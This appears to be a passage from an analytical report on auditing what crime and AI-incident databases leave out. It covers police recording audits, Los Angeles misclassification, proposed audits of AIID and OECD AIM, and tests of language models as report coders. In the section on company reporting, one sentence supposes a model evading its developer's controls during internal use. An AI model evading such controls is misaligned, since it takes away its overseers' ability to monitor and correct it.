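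HMICFRS estimates that police still failed to record about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025. They recorded 5,309,536 crimes, but about 2.3% of these (around 122,000) should not have been recorded, which leaves roughly 5.19 million. If that is 94.8% of the crimes they should have recorded, the full number is about 5.47 million, or about 285,000 more. The published total was only about 3% too low because the wrongly recorded crimes offset some of the missing ones.

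The 2.3% comes from a review of 19,414 reports. Police had recorded 16,257 crimes from them, 379 unnecessarily. Some were duplicates, some were accidents recorded as criminal damage, and some were second crimes where the rules allowed only one. Staff sometimes recorded a crime just in case. This often happened in forces that were trying to improve. By contrast, before its 2014 audit, HMIC had found no over-recording in almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces. If auditors check only for missing reports, the easiest way to pass is to record everything.

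The improvement since 2014 is hard to measure exactly because the 2023 rule change reduced the number of crimes that forces have to record per report, so they have fewer to miss. The Office for Statistics Regulation says that audits from 2023 onwards cannot be compared with earlier ones. HMICFRS gives a similar warning about violent crime but attributes the higher percentages largely to better recording. The rule change cannot explain most of the improvement, since 12.4 of the 14.3 percentage points came before it.

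Police forces also differ in how completely they record crime. In the 2021–25 audits, the lowest-scoring force recorded 86.4% of reported crimes and the highest recorded 98.1%. Two areas with the same number of reported crimes could therefore publish totals more than 13% apart, even if both forces coded every recorded crime correctly.

### Sampling the discard pile

Any system that filters reports produces a set of reports that someone looked at and decided not to count. The inspectors sample several of these sets separately.

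One code, "antisocial behaviour personal", is for behaviour aimed at a particular person or group. Inspectors read 2,242 incidents that police had closed under this code and found 777 crimes that police should have recorded. Police had recorded 403 of them, or 51.9%. Half of the 374 unrecorded crimes were harassment. In one case, young people threw eggs at the house of a man with learning disabilities and routinely banged on his windows. He told police he was afraid to leave home, but they recorded no crime. Police also used the code for incidents unrelated to antisocial behaviour, such as an accidental emergency call from a phone in someone's pocket.

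The 51.9% covers only incidents that police closed as antisocial behaviour, so it does not show that they miss half the crimes in all calls about such behaviour. If police recognise a crime early, they may close the incident under a different code. The incidents left in this category therefore contain an unusually high share of their mistakes, which is a good reason to read them. The inspectors found one missing crime for every six incidents in a category police used for events they mostly did not consider crimes.

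The estimate of 285,000 probably leaves out many of these cases. HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity inspections*, a set of explanatory notes, warns that the main audits focus on areas where inspectors expect to find crime, and that other areas, such as antisocial behaviour, may contain more. The 374 cannot be scaled up to estimate how many cases are missing, because inspectors took about 50 incidents from each force in date order, not at random.

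A second group consists of crimes that police recorded and later cancelled. In 2014, HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancelled reports of rape, violence and robbery and found that police had wrongly cancelled 664 of them (20%), including more than 200 rapes.

Reports can also stay in a category meant for unconfirmed cases. Police use the code N100 for a reported rape that they cannot yet record as a crime, for instance because they cannot trace the victim. In the 2021–25 audits, police had not recorded 132 of 1,892 rapes as rapes. They had put 64 under N100 and 26 under another crime, and recorded nothing for the other 42. An auditor who read every rape-related record might have found the first 90, but finding the other 42 required going back to the original reports.

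Some reports leave no record that can be checked later. HMIC estimated in 2014 that 92% of recorded crime came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, where inspectors could check the original report. The rest came through other routes, such as a conversation with an officer on patrol. A small check suggested that police were worse at recording crimes reported in these ways, so the 80.5% recording rate may have been an overestimate.

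### Fraud and the end of grading

The inspectorate has never audited fraud this way because, as ONS explains, police record it through a different process. Report Fraud instead has its own quality assurance team and automated audits. These may catch many mistakes, but City of London Police is checking its own work. An outside auditor could start with recorded calls and with the online reports that the software classified as incidents instead of crimes, since those reports have already been separated out.

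Outside audits of other crimes are also becoming less thorough. Between 2021 and 2025, HMICFRS graded forces on crime recording, rating nine outstanding and six as requiring improvement. For 2025–27 it has stopped giving these grades and will instead read a dip sample from each force, doing a full audit only if it becomes concerned. HMIC's 2014 report defines a dip sample as small and non-random, so the new checks are unlikely to produce an estimate comparable with the 94.8%.

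Past experience suggests this is risky. All nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation spoke to said inspections had been instrumental in improving their recording. Good recording doesn't always last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 round. The inspectorate says accuracy also declined gradually after an earlier auditor, the Audit Commission, stopped checking crime records in 2004.

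### Pressure from targets

A police force that has promised to cut crime can meet its target by recording less of it. HMIC looked for evidence of this in 2014. It wrote to 20 witnesses who had seemed to have direct evidence of pressure to record less crime, but the few who replied gave it nothing to support their claims. In an online survey, about a fifth of respondents who made recording decisions reported being pressured not to record a crime in the previous six months. They had chosen to take part, so the true share could be much lower.

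The inspectors did find some clear cases. One assistant chief constable, worried that burglary and robbery figures were too high, emailed all staff to say they should investigate such reports before recording them. Some officers took this to mean they need only record what they thought strictly necessary. But when HMIC analysed 1,159 failures to record a crime, it attributed about half to poor supervision and 21% to staff not knowing the rules. Most of the missing crimes can therefore be explained without a conspiracy, although poor supervision would also make deliberate omissions easier to hide.

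Philadelphia police withdrew their crime figures for 1996, 1997 and part of 1998 from the FBI's national statistics after finding widespread errors, including serious crimes recorded as minor ones. The city's sex-crimes unit had also filed many rape complaints under "investigation of person", which was not a crime category. After The Philadelphia Inquirer exposed the practice in 1999, police reopened around 2,000 old cases and found hundreds of rapes. Police have since let women's organisations read the unit's files every year, including rejected complaints, which is one of the few examples of outsiders regularly checking what police leave out.

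### The Los Angeles investigations

For *Times Investigation* (2014), Los Angeles Times reporters obtained short summaries of more than 94,000 crimes from the year ending September 2013. They searched for words such as "stab" and "knife", then read thousands of summaries to find serious crimes that police had recorded as minor. Police had recorded one case as a simple assault even though a man had stabbed his wife in the face with a screwdriver and thrown her down a flight of stairs.

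The reporters also checked their own coding. Five outside experts divided up a random sample of 400 incidents and agreed with the newspaper in 90% of the cases where it said police had recorded a serious crime as minor. The police department reviewed another 200 and accepted that it had misclassified 89% of them. After removing doubtful cases, the reporters counted nearly 1,200 misclassified violent crimes, almost 1,100 of them aggravated assaults. Correcting these errors would have raised the recorded number of aggravated assaults by almost 14% and the total for violent crime from 16,849 to 18,046.

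A second investigation by the newspaper found that police had recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor between 2005 and 2012, according to WitnessLA's *Eight Years of Misclassified Crime*. DNAinfo's *LAPD Underreported Violent Assaults While Bratton Was Commissioner* (2015) reports that this reduced recorded violent crime by 7%.

The inspector general's review, which estimated that the true count of aggravated assaults was about 36% higher than recorded, estimated that about 3,200 were misclassified in 2013 alone. That is roughly three times the newspaper's figure for a slightly different 12 months. Part of the gap comes from threats with a weapon, which police had not usually treated as aggravated assaults and which made up 27% of the errors the review found. Without them, the estimate would still be more than twice the newspaper's. A keyword search finds only cases whose summaries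 contain the search terms, so its result is best treated as a minimum.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General avoided this problem by dividing the minor crimes into two groups. It used the department's codes for details such as "aimed gun" or "choked" to pick out about 2,500 suspicious cases a year, and drew 2,345 for review. These gave it many errors to study. It also drew a random sample of 1,550 from the remaining simple assaults to find out how many errors the search had missed.

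### Was it deliberate?

Criminologist Eli Silverman told the Los Angeles Times that honest mistakes should go in both directions in similar numbers, but its reporters found that nearly all of them turned serious crimes into minor ones. This imbalance is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks. The department's 2014 figures showed that similar error rates still put far more serious assaults in the minor category than minor assaults in the serious one, because the minor category is so much larger. The reporters had also searched specifically for words that suggested a serious crime.

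The inspector general found ordinary causes for most of the errors. Between 2008 and 2013, more than three quarters of domestic violence and child abuse reports did not state whether the assault was simple or aggravated, and clerks often defaulted to simple. The database had no code for "felony battery", a battery causing serious injury, so clerks were likely to enter plain "battery", which the computer counted as a simple assault. Both problems unintentionally lowered the count of serious crimes.

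Targets could still have mattered, because people under pressure to reduce crime have little reason to fix a default that makes it look lower. A 2009 audit had found that one in ten simple assaults should have been coded as aggravated, and the auditors could not determine who was responsible for choosing the code. Nevertheless, in 2011 the department's top auditor told the Police Commission that the department was "doing relatively well". Fixing the problem also made the rise in aggravated assaults look larger. The department was on course to report a 27% rise in 2015, but the inspector general projected 13% after adjusting both years' figures for missed cases.

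Showing intent takes evidence about the people who made the decisions, and even that may not settle the question. An internal investigation found that a detective had downgraded nearly 100 serious assaults in seven months of 2008, and two clerks said he had ordered them to record all domestic violence as minor. His captain concluded that he had tried to "cook the books". The detective denied it. The police chief decided that the detective had not acted deliberately, but removed him as a supervisor.

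Reducing the opportunity for manipulation is easier than proving manipulation afterwards. Police forces in England and Wales now separate the staff who record crimes from those responsible for performance, an arrangement one force described to the regulator as a "sterile corridor". In Los Angeles, the inspector general recommended a better system for tracking reclassifications, and the police department agreed that its next database should log every change.

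### Submissions that AIID rejects

A published AIID entry can't show whether the editors wrongly rejected another submission, so an audit would have to start with everything people submitted.

The editors would need to keep each submission with its date, their decision and the rule they applied. Each year, two outside reviewers would read random samples of the submissions that editors had accepted as new, added to existing incidents or rejected, without knowing the editors' decisions. The samples would include submissions added to existing incidents because a new incident attached to an old entry is left out of the count, just as a rejected one is.

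Suppose the editors accept 400 submissions as new incidents in a year and reject 600. Reviewers read 150 of the rejected ones and decide that nine (6%) met the rules. That suggests the editors wrongly rejected about 36 of the 600, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 66. If all 400 accepted incidents were correct and none of the 36 duplicated another incident, the editors would have recorded about 92% of the incidents submitted to them. Reviewers would use the sample of accepted submissions to check whether the editors had also accepted cases that did not qualify.

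A public database may be under pressure to record more, since a larger total attracts attention and perhaps funding. The police forces that recorded crimes just in case show that over-recording can happen. Reviewers should report both incidents that were wrongly left out and incidents that were wrongly included, and nobody should set the editors a target for new incidents.

Like the police audits, this one can't find incidents that nobody reported.

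### Articles that OECD AIM's filter drops

OECD AIM's discard pile is much larger, because most of the news articles its software scans have nothing to do with AI harm. A simple random sample would be almost useless. If reviewers read 1,000 articles from a pile of one million and found no incidents, as many as about 3,000 articles in the pile (0.3%) could still describe incidents.

The Los Angeles method would work better. Auditors could search the dropped articles, in each language the system covers, for those that mention AI or an algorithm along with a word such as "injured", "arrested" or "lawsuit". They would read a large sample of these and a smaller random sample of the rest. They would then check whether OECD AIM already had each incident they found from another article, since losing one of ten stories about a crash does not remove the crash from the count.

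Auditors could also start with a list of incidents from court decisions and regulators' notices and look for each one in OECD AIM. If an incident was missing, they could trace whether the system had never scanned a relevant article, had labelled it "neither" or had merged it with a different event. AIID entries would be less useful for this test, because both databases rely on news stories and may miss the same incidents. The OECD would have to give auditors the dropped articles, or at least their links and labels, but the companies involved would not have to provide anything.

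### Events that companies decide not to report

A company that decides whether its own events must be reported under the new reporting laws has much more to lose from reporting than a database editor does, and it keeps the records of events it decides not to report in its own files.

Suppose a developer receives 2,000 complaints, safety alerts and internal fault reports in a year. Its staff send 40 to the legal team, which reports two to the authorities. Auditors who read only the 38 that the lawyers rejected would miss any serious incident among the 1,960 that never reached them. Sampling police incidents by their closing code has the same problem. Auditors should therefore sample from all 2,000, with extra cases from those that mention injury, loss of control or a failed safeguard. They would apply the legal definition themselves, then compare their decisions with the company's.

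The auditors would need the original complaint, the relevant system logs and a record of any later change to the event's severity. They should choose the sample themselves, from a period that ended before the company knew about the audit. The person who decides what to report should not have a bonus or target that depends on a low number of incidents.

Nobody outside the company can do this audit without access to its logs. A regulator could compare the reports it receives with court cases and news stories, and ask why a company had not reported a particular event. That would catch some omissions, but only for events that were already public. If a model evaded its developer's controls during internal use and the company decided the risk was too small to report, the only evidence might be in the company's own records.

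## Using language models as coders

People can hand-code a sample of reports for most databases but often can't hand-code every new report, so software increasingly does the first coding. Crime researchers had already automated some of this work with older methods. The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS), a research programme at the University of Michigan, and the organisation Measures for Justice built a tool that turns the free-text charge descriptions in court records into standard offence codes. CJARS's *TOC* reports that the developers trained the tool on hundreds of thousands of hand-coded records, and slides by Mueller Smith put the number at more than 300,000.

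AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents are far too few to train a classifier this way. A language model needs only the codebook to start, which makes it attractive for a small database. But developers also need hand-coded records to test their software, and without them nobody can tell how often the model is wrong.

### From a report to a code

The simplest method is to put the codebook's definition and the report into the prompt. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024) applied this method to Boston police officers' notes on their encounters with the public. The models classified whether each note described someone experiencing mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. They first wrote up to two sentences matching quotes from the note to the definition, then answered "positive", "inconclusive"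 or "negative". If an answer was in the wrong format, the software prompted the model again, up to three times.

Quotes speed up review, and software can check that the quoted words are in the report, but they don't show that the code is right. *WCLD* (2023), a dataset of Wisconsin court cases, used GPT-4 to classify about 45,000 different charge descriptions as violent or not. When asked about the same ambiguous description more than once, the model sometimes changed its answer and gave a plausible explanation for each answer.

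Researchers can also prompt a model for scores instead of one category. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), the model reads a police report, writes a one-sentence justification and then scores from 0 to 100 how well the incident fits a type of crime. The prompt rules out using later charging decisions as evidence. The wrongful arrest in Detroit could score highly for both discrimination and system failure if each domain had its own score.

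Severity is harder to code because a report's tone can influence the rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker dealt with this. In one request, the model summarised the incident, listed the harms and assigned the risk categories. In a second request, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. However, the model can't rate a harm in the second request if it missed that harm in the first.

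Since a model may answer differently each time, Relins and colleagues ran every note ten times and used the majority answer, or "inconclusive" if there was no majority. This removes random slips but can make systematic mistakes more common. Suppose there are two possible codes and a model gives the wrong one for a report in 30% of runs. In ten runs, the wrong code wins a majority only about 5% of the time. If the model is wrong in 70% of runs, perhaps because the codebook has no rule for cloned voices, the wrong code wins about 85% of the time.

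The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the number of runs. When Relins and colleagues gave a small Llama model the codebook's definition of alcohol dependence, its majority answer was "positive" for 26.5% of 4,000 notes. With instructions the researchers had refined by studying the models' mistakes, the figure was 0.5%. A database using the first prompt would therefore have reported about 50 times as many cases as one using the second. For a larger Llama model, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%. These models are old, and the difference was much smaller for the larger one, so current models are probably less sensitive to wording.

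Researchers therefore need to refine prompts on one set of reports and test them on another, as Relins and colleagues did. The safest test set is a locked one: experts code it before anyone writes the prompt, and the researchers use it only after the prompt is final. If they change the prompt after seeing the result, they need a new test set.

### The MIT pilot

Mylius reported in 2025 that the language model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of spot-checked incidents, and advised readers to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative. The pilot MIT published in June 2026 was a more systematic test.

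The team chose ten incidents from AIID, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports, using the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They coded each incident under five taxonomies: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU AI Act, the cause, the domain and the subdomain.

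The team compared the answers of eight models with the codes that the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. The tracker was using one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. The other seven were possible replacements: Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.2, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The baseline was the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion. On the two ordered scales, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level.

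| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models' agreement with the consensus, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models at or above the human baseline |
| EU risk level | 10 | Far below the baseline, with four models under zero |
| Cause | 30 | All eight models well above the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Most models close to the baseline |
| Subdomain | 10 | At the baseline or about one incident below it |

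Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had a negative kappa on EU risk level, so they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Across all the models and prompts, 43% of errors put the risk too high and 57% too low. MIT thinks the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart.

The team then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, focusing on answers that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

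The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its ratings 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%. Despite this inconsistency, Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline for severity, which was possible only because that baseline is so low.

### What ten incidents can establish

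MIT concluded that the models were comparable in accuracy to the human baseline and were a viable way to expand the tracker. The pilot only weakly supports the accuracy claim, mainly because it covered just ten incidents. If a model matches the experts on seven of the ten, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With 200 incidents and the same 70% agreement, the range would be 63% to 76%. The severity comparison has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents, so one misunderstood report can affect ten ratings.

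The result for EU risk level has another problem because the team revised the prompt using the same ten incidents on which it measured the improvement. Suppose six prompts would each code 60% of all incidents correctly. Each would have a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and if their errors were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Prompts with similar wording share many errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of several scores on a small sample still tends to be too high. The team also planned to keep refining the prompt until agreement reached the human baseline, so reaching it is poor evidence that the prompt will work on other incidents.

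The human baseline was easier to reach than it sounds, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose two reviewers code ten incidents and agree on seven, then discuss the other three and adopt one reviewer's code for each. On average, each reviewer matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on seven equals the human baseline but makes twice as many mistakes as the average reviewer. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the reviewers helped write the answers. Scoring a third expert, who took no part in the discussion, against the same consensus would give a better comparison.

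Matching human agreement is also a weak standard when people disagree a lot. A weighted kappa of 0.31 means the experts often gave the same harm quite different severity ratings. Using a model that does equally well is no worse than replacing one expert with another, but neither one's rating is a sound basis for calling a particular incident serious. Finding out why the experts disagreed would be more useful. If the reports lacked the facts, the codebook should allow "not known". If the severity levels were vague, narrower questions might work better, such as whether anyone needed hospital treatment.

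MIT acknowledges most of the problems with sample size. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and proposes more incidents and more reviewers per incident. Because it developed the new prompt on the pilot sample, it plans to set aside some human-coded incidents in its next, larger study. It suggests scoring every category instead of choosing one. The larger study should also cover the three types of harm that the tracker now rates but the pilot left out.

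The ten-incident pilot is more useful for finding faults. Before MIT recoded the whole database, the pilot showed that the risk-level prompt was failing. It also gave MIT a reasonable basis for choosing between models.

### Official crash codes as a test

Traffic police have much larger collections for testing models, because a crash record usually contains both an officer's narrative and official codes. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, gave six models the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models coded six features, including the type of collision, the lighting and whether the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They could answer "999" if the narrative didn't give enough information.

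The best model, GPT-5.5 High, matched the official code for 38.5% of the values. A crude set of keyword rules, which searched for words such as "sideswipe", matched 57.1%, and always choosing the most common code would have matched 76.5%. GPT-5.5 High ranked first by kappa, but its score of 0.28 was barely better than the 0.26 for the keyword rules. Always choosing the most common code had a kappa of zero.

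Most of the mismatches were abstentions, which counted as disagreements whenever the official record had a specific code. The narratives averaged only 35 words, while the official coders had the full crash report. GPT-5.5 High matched the official code for pedestrian or cyclist involvement in 97.5% of crashes, but it matched the code for lighting in only 0.6%, because the models almost always abstained by answering "999". An officer who has ticked "dark" on a form may see no reason to repeat it in the narrative. Bharati and colleagues consider this kind of explanation plausible but did not check the narratives for it. When the models chose a specific code, it matched the official one 88% to 95% of the time.

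The official code can also be the less complete source. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) coded 195,857 Texas crash narratives for about $30 using Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities and writes no text. To test the answers, three trained coders read 400 narratives and judged whether each stated particular facts, such as a driver's drug use. They used the same definitions as the model but did not see its answers or the official codes. They produced 2,416 usable judgments.

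For the nine features that also had an official code, Jev's kappa was always lower against that code than against the human coders, by a median of 0.26. For drug involvement, it was 0.48 against the official code and 0.96 against the coders. If an officer writes that a driver had taken drugs but leaves the drug field blank, a model that reads the narrative correctly appears to be wrong.

When Jev found a factor that the official code did not record, the coders confirmed it in 59% of cases. The figure was 77% for features that Jev generally coded well and 24% for those it coded badly. Treating all the extra cases as official omissions would therefore have added many errors to the record. Rafe and Das left out 49 judgments that the coders had disputed or found unclear. Counting these as model errors lowers their main accuracy score from 0.91 to 0.88.

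Both studies show that a fair test must give the experts and the model the same text. MIT did this in its pilot. AIID's existing CSET codes may be a poor substitute for a new test set, because editors may have added articles to an incident since CSET coded it. A model that correctly used a newer article would then be marked wrong.

The Texas study also shows that human agreement can be a high standard for a model to meet. Its coders answered narrow questions about what a narrative stated, and their kappa with one another was typically 0.95. "Human-level agreement" can therefore mean a kappa of 0.95 in one study and 0.31 in another.

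### Fraud and complaint reports

Fraud victims' reports are closer to AI incident reports because they are usually unproven and the categories often depend on interpretation. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to code 10,994 public reports for 11 ways fraudsters manipulate victims. Two of the researchers independently coded 228 of the reports. Their average kappa was 0.68 with each other and 0.69 with the model.

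Agreement varied widely between categories. Claims to represent an authority were easy to recognise, with a kappa of 0.88 between the two people and 0.84 between the model and people. For gifts or small payouts meant to make the victim feel obliged, the figures were 0.49 and 0.42, although such cases were rare enough to make kappa unstable.

Some of the resulting counts would badly mislead a reader who took them literally. The model found that the fraudster had built an emotional or romantic connection in only 4.9% of romance scams, compared with 18.2% of business and investment frauds, even though romance scams rely on such a connection. Wen and colleagues suggest that victims may leave out such details or find them too personal, and that the model may miss implicit signs. The two human coders worked from the same reports, so their agreement with the model can't show how often fraudsters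 used the tactic. The 4.9% is better understood as the share of romance scam reports in which the model found the tactic clearly described.

Researchers can also test a model before they have any reference labels. Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026), in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, asked five models to find impostor scams and identity theft in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, first without a definition and then with guidance from each of six consumer-protection agencies. If the guidance greatly changed a model's answers, they took the change as a sign that the model did not understand the category.

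They then checked this method against complaints they had coded by hand. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave stable and fairly accurate answers on impostor scams. GPT 5.5 found 90% of the scams, and 82% of the complaints it flagged were impostor scams. The other three models were less stable, and on average only 61% of the complaints they flagged were impostor scams. All five models were unstable on identity theft. The method is an easy first check, but it can't replace a test set, because a model that correctly follows two agencies' different definitions of identity theft should change its answers.

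An earlier study of the same bureau's complaints shows why the test reports must resemble the ones that the model will code. Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon (2024), in *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning*, combined Gemini and GPT-4 to separate scams, where a victim is tricked into paying, from other fraud. They accepted a complaint as a scam only if both models' answers to a set of prompts supported that label. In samples of the accepted complaints, 97% of those that consumers had filed under "fraud or scam" were scams, compared with only 25% of those from the bureau's other complaints. A model tested on published AIID entries could likewise be less accurate at screening an AI incident database's raw submissions.

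### Mistakes that several models make

Using several models helps most when they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. One complaint in the 2024 study described a stranger withdrawing money from a company's account. This was fraud but not a scam, because nobody had tricked the company into paying. GPT-4 and Gemini both called it a scam, partly because most of the complaint was about the bank's poor response. Checking one model's code against the other's would have missed the error and made the wrong code look more reliable.

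The Arkansas results suggest how common shared mistakes might be. The six models failed to match the official code for collision type on 21% to 47% of crashes, depending on the model. If these failures had been independent, all six would have missed the official code on about 0.07% of crashes, or three, even counting abstentions as misses. But all six gave the same code, different from the official one, on 1.7% of crashes, or about 71.

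These 71 crashes could be model errors, official errors or a mixture, since nobody read them to decide. The models' answers were far from independent, because the models were given the same narrative and prompt, and their training data probably overlapped. If a narrative is misleading or a definition has a gap, six models may all fail in the same way, as the two coders did with the cloned-voice scams.

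Unanimous answers can also mean that the models found nothing. In Arkansas, all six models agreed about the lighting in 99.5% of crashes, answering "999" every time. A database that reports agreement between models should count shared codes and shared abstentions separately. A person should also read a random sample of the unanimous cases, because reviewers who see only disagreements will never find a mistake that all the models share.

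### Deciding what people should check

Most database teams can't check every code, so they need a way to identify the doubtful ones. One approach is to let the model abstain, but models differ widely in how often they do. In Arkansas, Claude Fable 5 assigned a specific code to 29% of the values, and 94.5% of those codes matched the official record. GPT-5.5 High assigned one to 43%, and 88.7% matched. GPT-5.5 High supplied about 3,480 more codes, with roughly 830 more mismatches. The better choice depends on how much missing codes matter and who will check the extra ones.

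Another approach is to ask the model for a probability and send uncertain cases to a person. This works well only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the reports given a probability of 80% belong in the category. Rafe and Das compared Jev with two frontier models on the Texas narratives. In the table, precision is the share of flagged facts that the coders confirmed, and recall is the share of facts found by the coders that the model also flagged. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the true rates.

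| Model | Precision | Recall | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 90.2% | 91.5% | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.9% | 97.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 81.4% | 0.3 |

The most accurate model had the worst calibration, so people running a database can't assume that a more accurate coder also gives better-calibrated probabilities. Jev's probabilities averaged 4.8%, although only 2.7% of the facts were present. Adding them up to estimate a total would have given a figure about 80% too high. Adjusting the probabilities with the human judgments cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

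Rare categories are especially difficult. Jev never gave a probability below 1%, but the coders' judgments implied that only about 0.2% of narratives mentioned a pregnancy. Its probabilities for pregnancy averaged 1.2%, mostly because it gave 1% to thousands of narratives that didn't mention pregnancy. For a rare AI harm, counting the reports with probabilities above a chosen threshold would be safer than adding up the probabilities.

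Rafe and Das also calculated what share of Jev's flags a person would need to check so that at least 90% of the unchecked ones were right. The share was 72% for wrong-way driving and zero for several other features, including vehicle defects, where 96% of the flags were right. But Jev found only 54% of the crashes that involved a defect, so an agency that checked only flagged reports would have missed the rest and concluded that vehicle defects needed no review.

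Reviewers of AI incidents should read some reports that the model confidently left out of a category, as well as the doubtful ones. As in any audit, they should read both kinds without seeing the existing code, especially because a model's plausible explanation could sway them.

### When the model changes

A language model can change without anyone at the database deciding to replace it, unlike a police codebook, which changes only when someone revises it. According to Mylius, the tracker's tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet". A database that always uses the latest version may code its spring incidents with one model and its autumn incidents with another, and any difference in how the two models code will look like a trend in the incidents.

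Suppose a database adds 400 incidents every year, 80 of which are fraud. At the end of the first year, its maintainers replace the language model that codes the incidents.

| | Year 1, old model | Year 2, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds coded as fraud | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Other incidents coded as fraud | 16 of 320 | 32 of 320 |
| Recorded frauds | 76 | 104 |
| Correct codes | 364 of 400 (91%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

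Recorded fraud rises by 37% because the new model applies the code more readily, although the amount of fraud hasn't changed and the two models are almost equally accurate. Such differences occur in practice. In the Texas data, GPT-5.6 Sol would have flagged about 16% fewer facts than the coders found, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2% more. Switching from Sol to Fable would have raised the total by about 21%.

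The best remedy for a small database is to recode every incident with the new model, as MIT plans to do with its new model and prompts. MIT should also keep the old codes, with the exact model version, prompt and date, so that researchers can see how much of a trend comes from the change in coding. If a database is too large to recode, its maintainers can run both models on a sample from the same year, as a fraud agency would do with its old and new lists of categories.

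Rafe and Das requested a fixed version of Jev and recorded the version that answered each request. This record would have revealed an unannounced change but could not have prevented one, and they warn that tests of commercial models are "perishable". Bharati and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026, a month after MIT recommended Opus 4.6. A database's staff can use a locked test set to repeat the same check on each new version, as long as nobody has used that set to adjust the prompt. An open model running on the database's own computers would stay the same until the staff chose to change it, but it might be less accurate than the newest commercial model.

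Even if a model recodes every incident, it may treat old and new ones differently. Its training data may include years of coverage of the fatal 2018 Uber crash but nothing about a crash last month. MIT told its reviewers not to use outside knowledge, but Bharati and colleagues point out that a prompt can't force a model to obey the same instruction. The model might therefore code famous older cases using facts that aren't in the database's reports.

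Researchers could test for this by changing the names, places and dates in a sample of older reports and coding them again. If removing the name "Uber" changed the codes for the 2018 crash, the model would probably be using information from outside the report. Relins and colleagues used a similar method to look for bias. They changed the race and gender of the people in the Boston notes and found very little effect on the codes beyond chance.

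## How AI incidents differ in number and in kind of harm

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives about as many complaints in 14 hours as the AI Incident Database (AIID) has incidents in total. With so few records, AIID can run checks that no fraud agency could, but many of its categories have too few incidents to show a trend. A fraud complaint usually has a victim and often a sum of money, while an AI incident may involve a pattern across thousands of decisions, a death with a disputed cause or a false video that harmed no particular person.

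The table gives recent totals. The IC3 figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Consumer Sentinel figures come from SecurityWeek's *Fraud Losses Reached $12.5 Billion in 2024* and, for 2025, from Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The OECD AIM figure comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

| System | Period | Records |
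|---|---|---|
| Police in England and Wales | Year to March 2025 | 5.3 million crimes |
| Consumer Sentinel, all reports | 2024 | 6.47 million |
| Consumer Sentinel, fraud only | 2025 | About 3 million |
| IC3 | 2025 | 1,008,597 complaints |
| OECD AIM | All years to November 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| AIID | All years to July 2026 | About 1,600 incidents |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incidents from May to July, which took the numbering to Incident 1618. Atherton had counted 109 in the previous three-month roundup and 108 in the one before that.

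At 15 minutes per incident, two people could each code all of AIID in about 11 weeks, then keep up with new incidents by working about a week every three months. Doing the same for every IC3 complaint from 2025 would take them about 280 working years combined. AIID's coders could therefore measure agreement on every incident instead of a sample, and fix each wrong code instead of adjusting totals. But most categories would still have very few cases, even if every code were correct.

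### Why eight incidents can't show a trend

Atherton sorts the 148 new incidents into ten themes. The largest, scams and impersonation, has 27 incidents, and the smallest, economic and employment harms, has five. The theme for public-sector power and civil rights, which includes wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, has eight.

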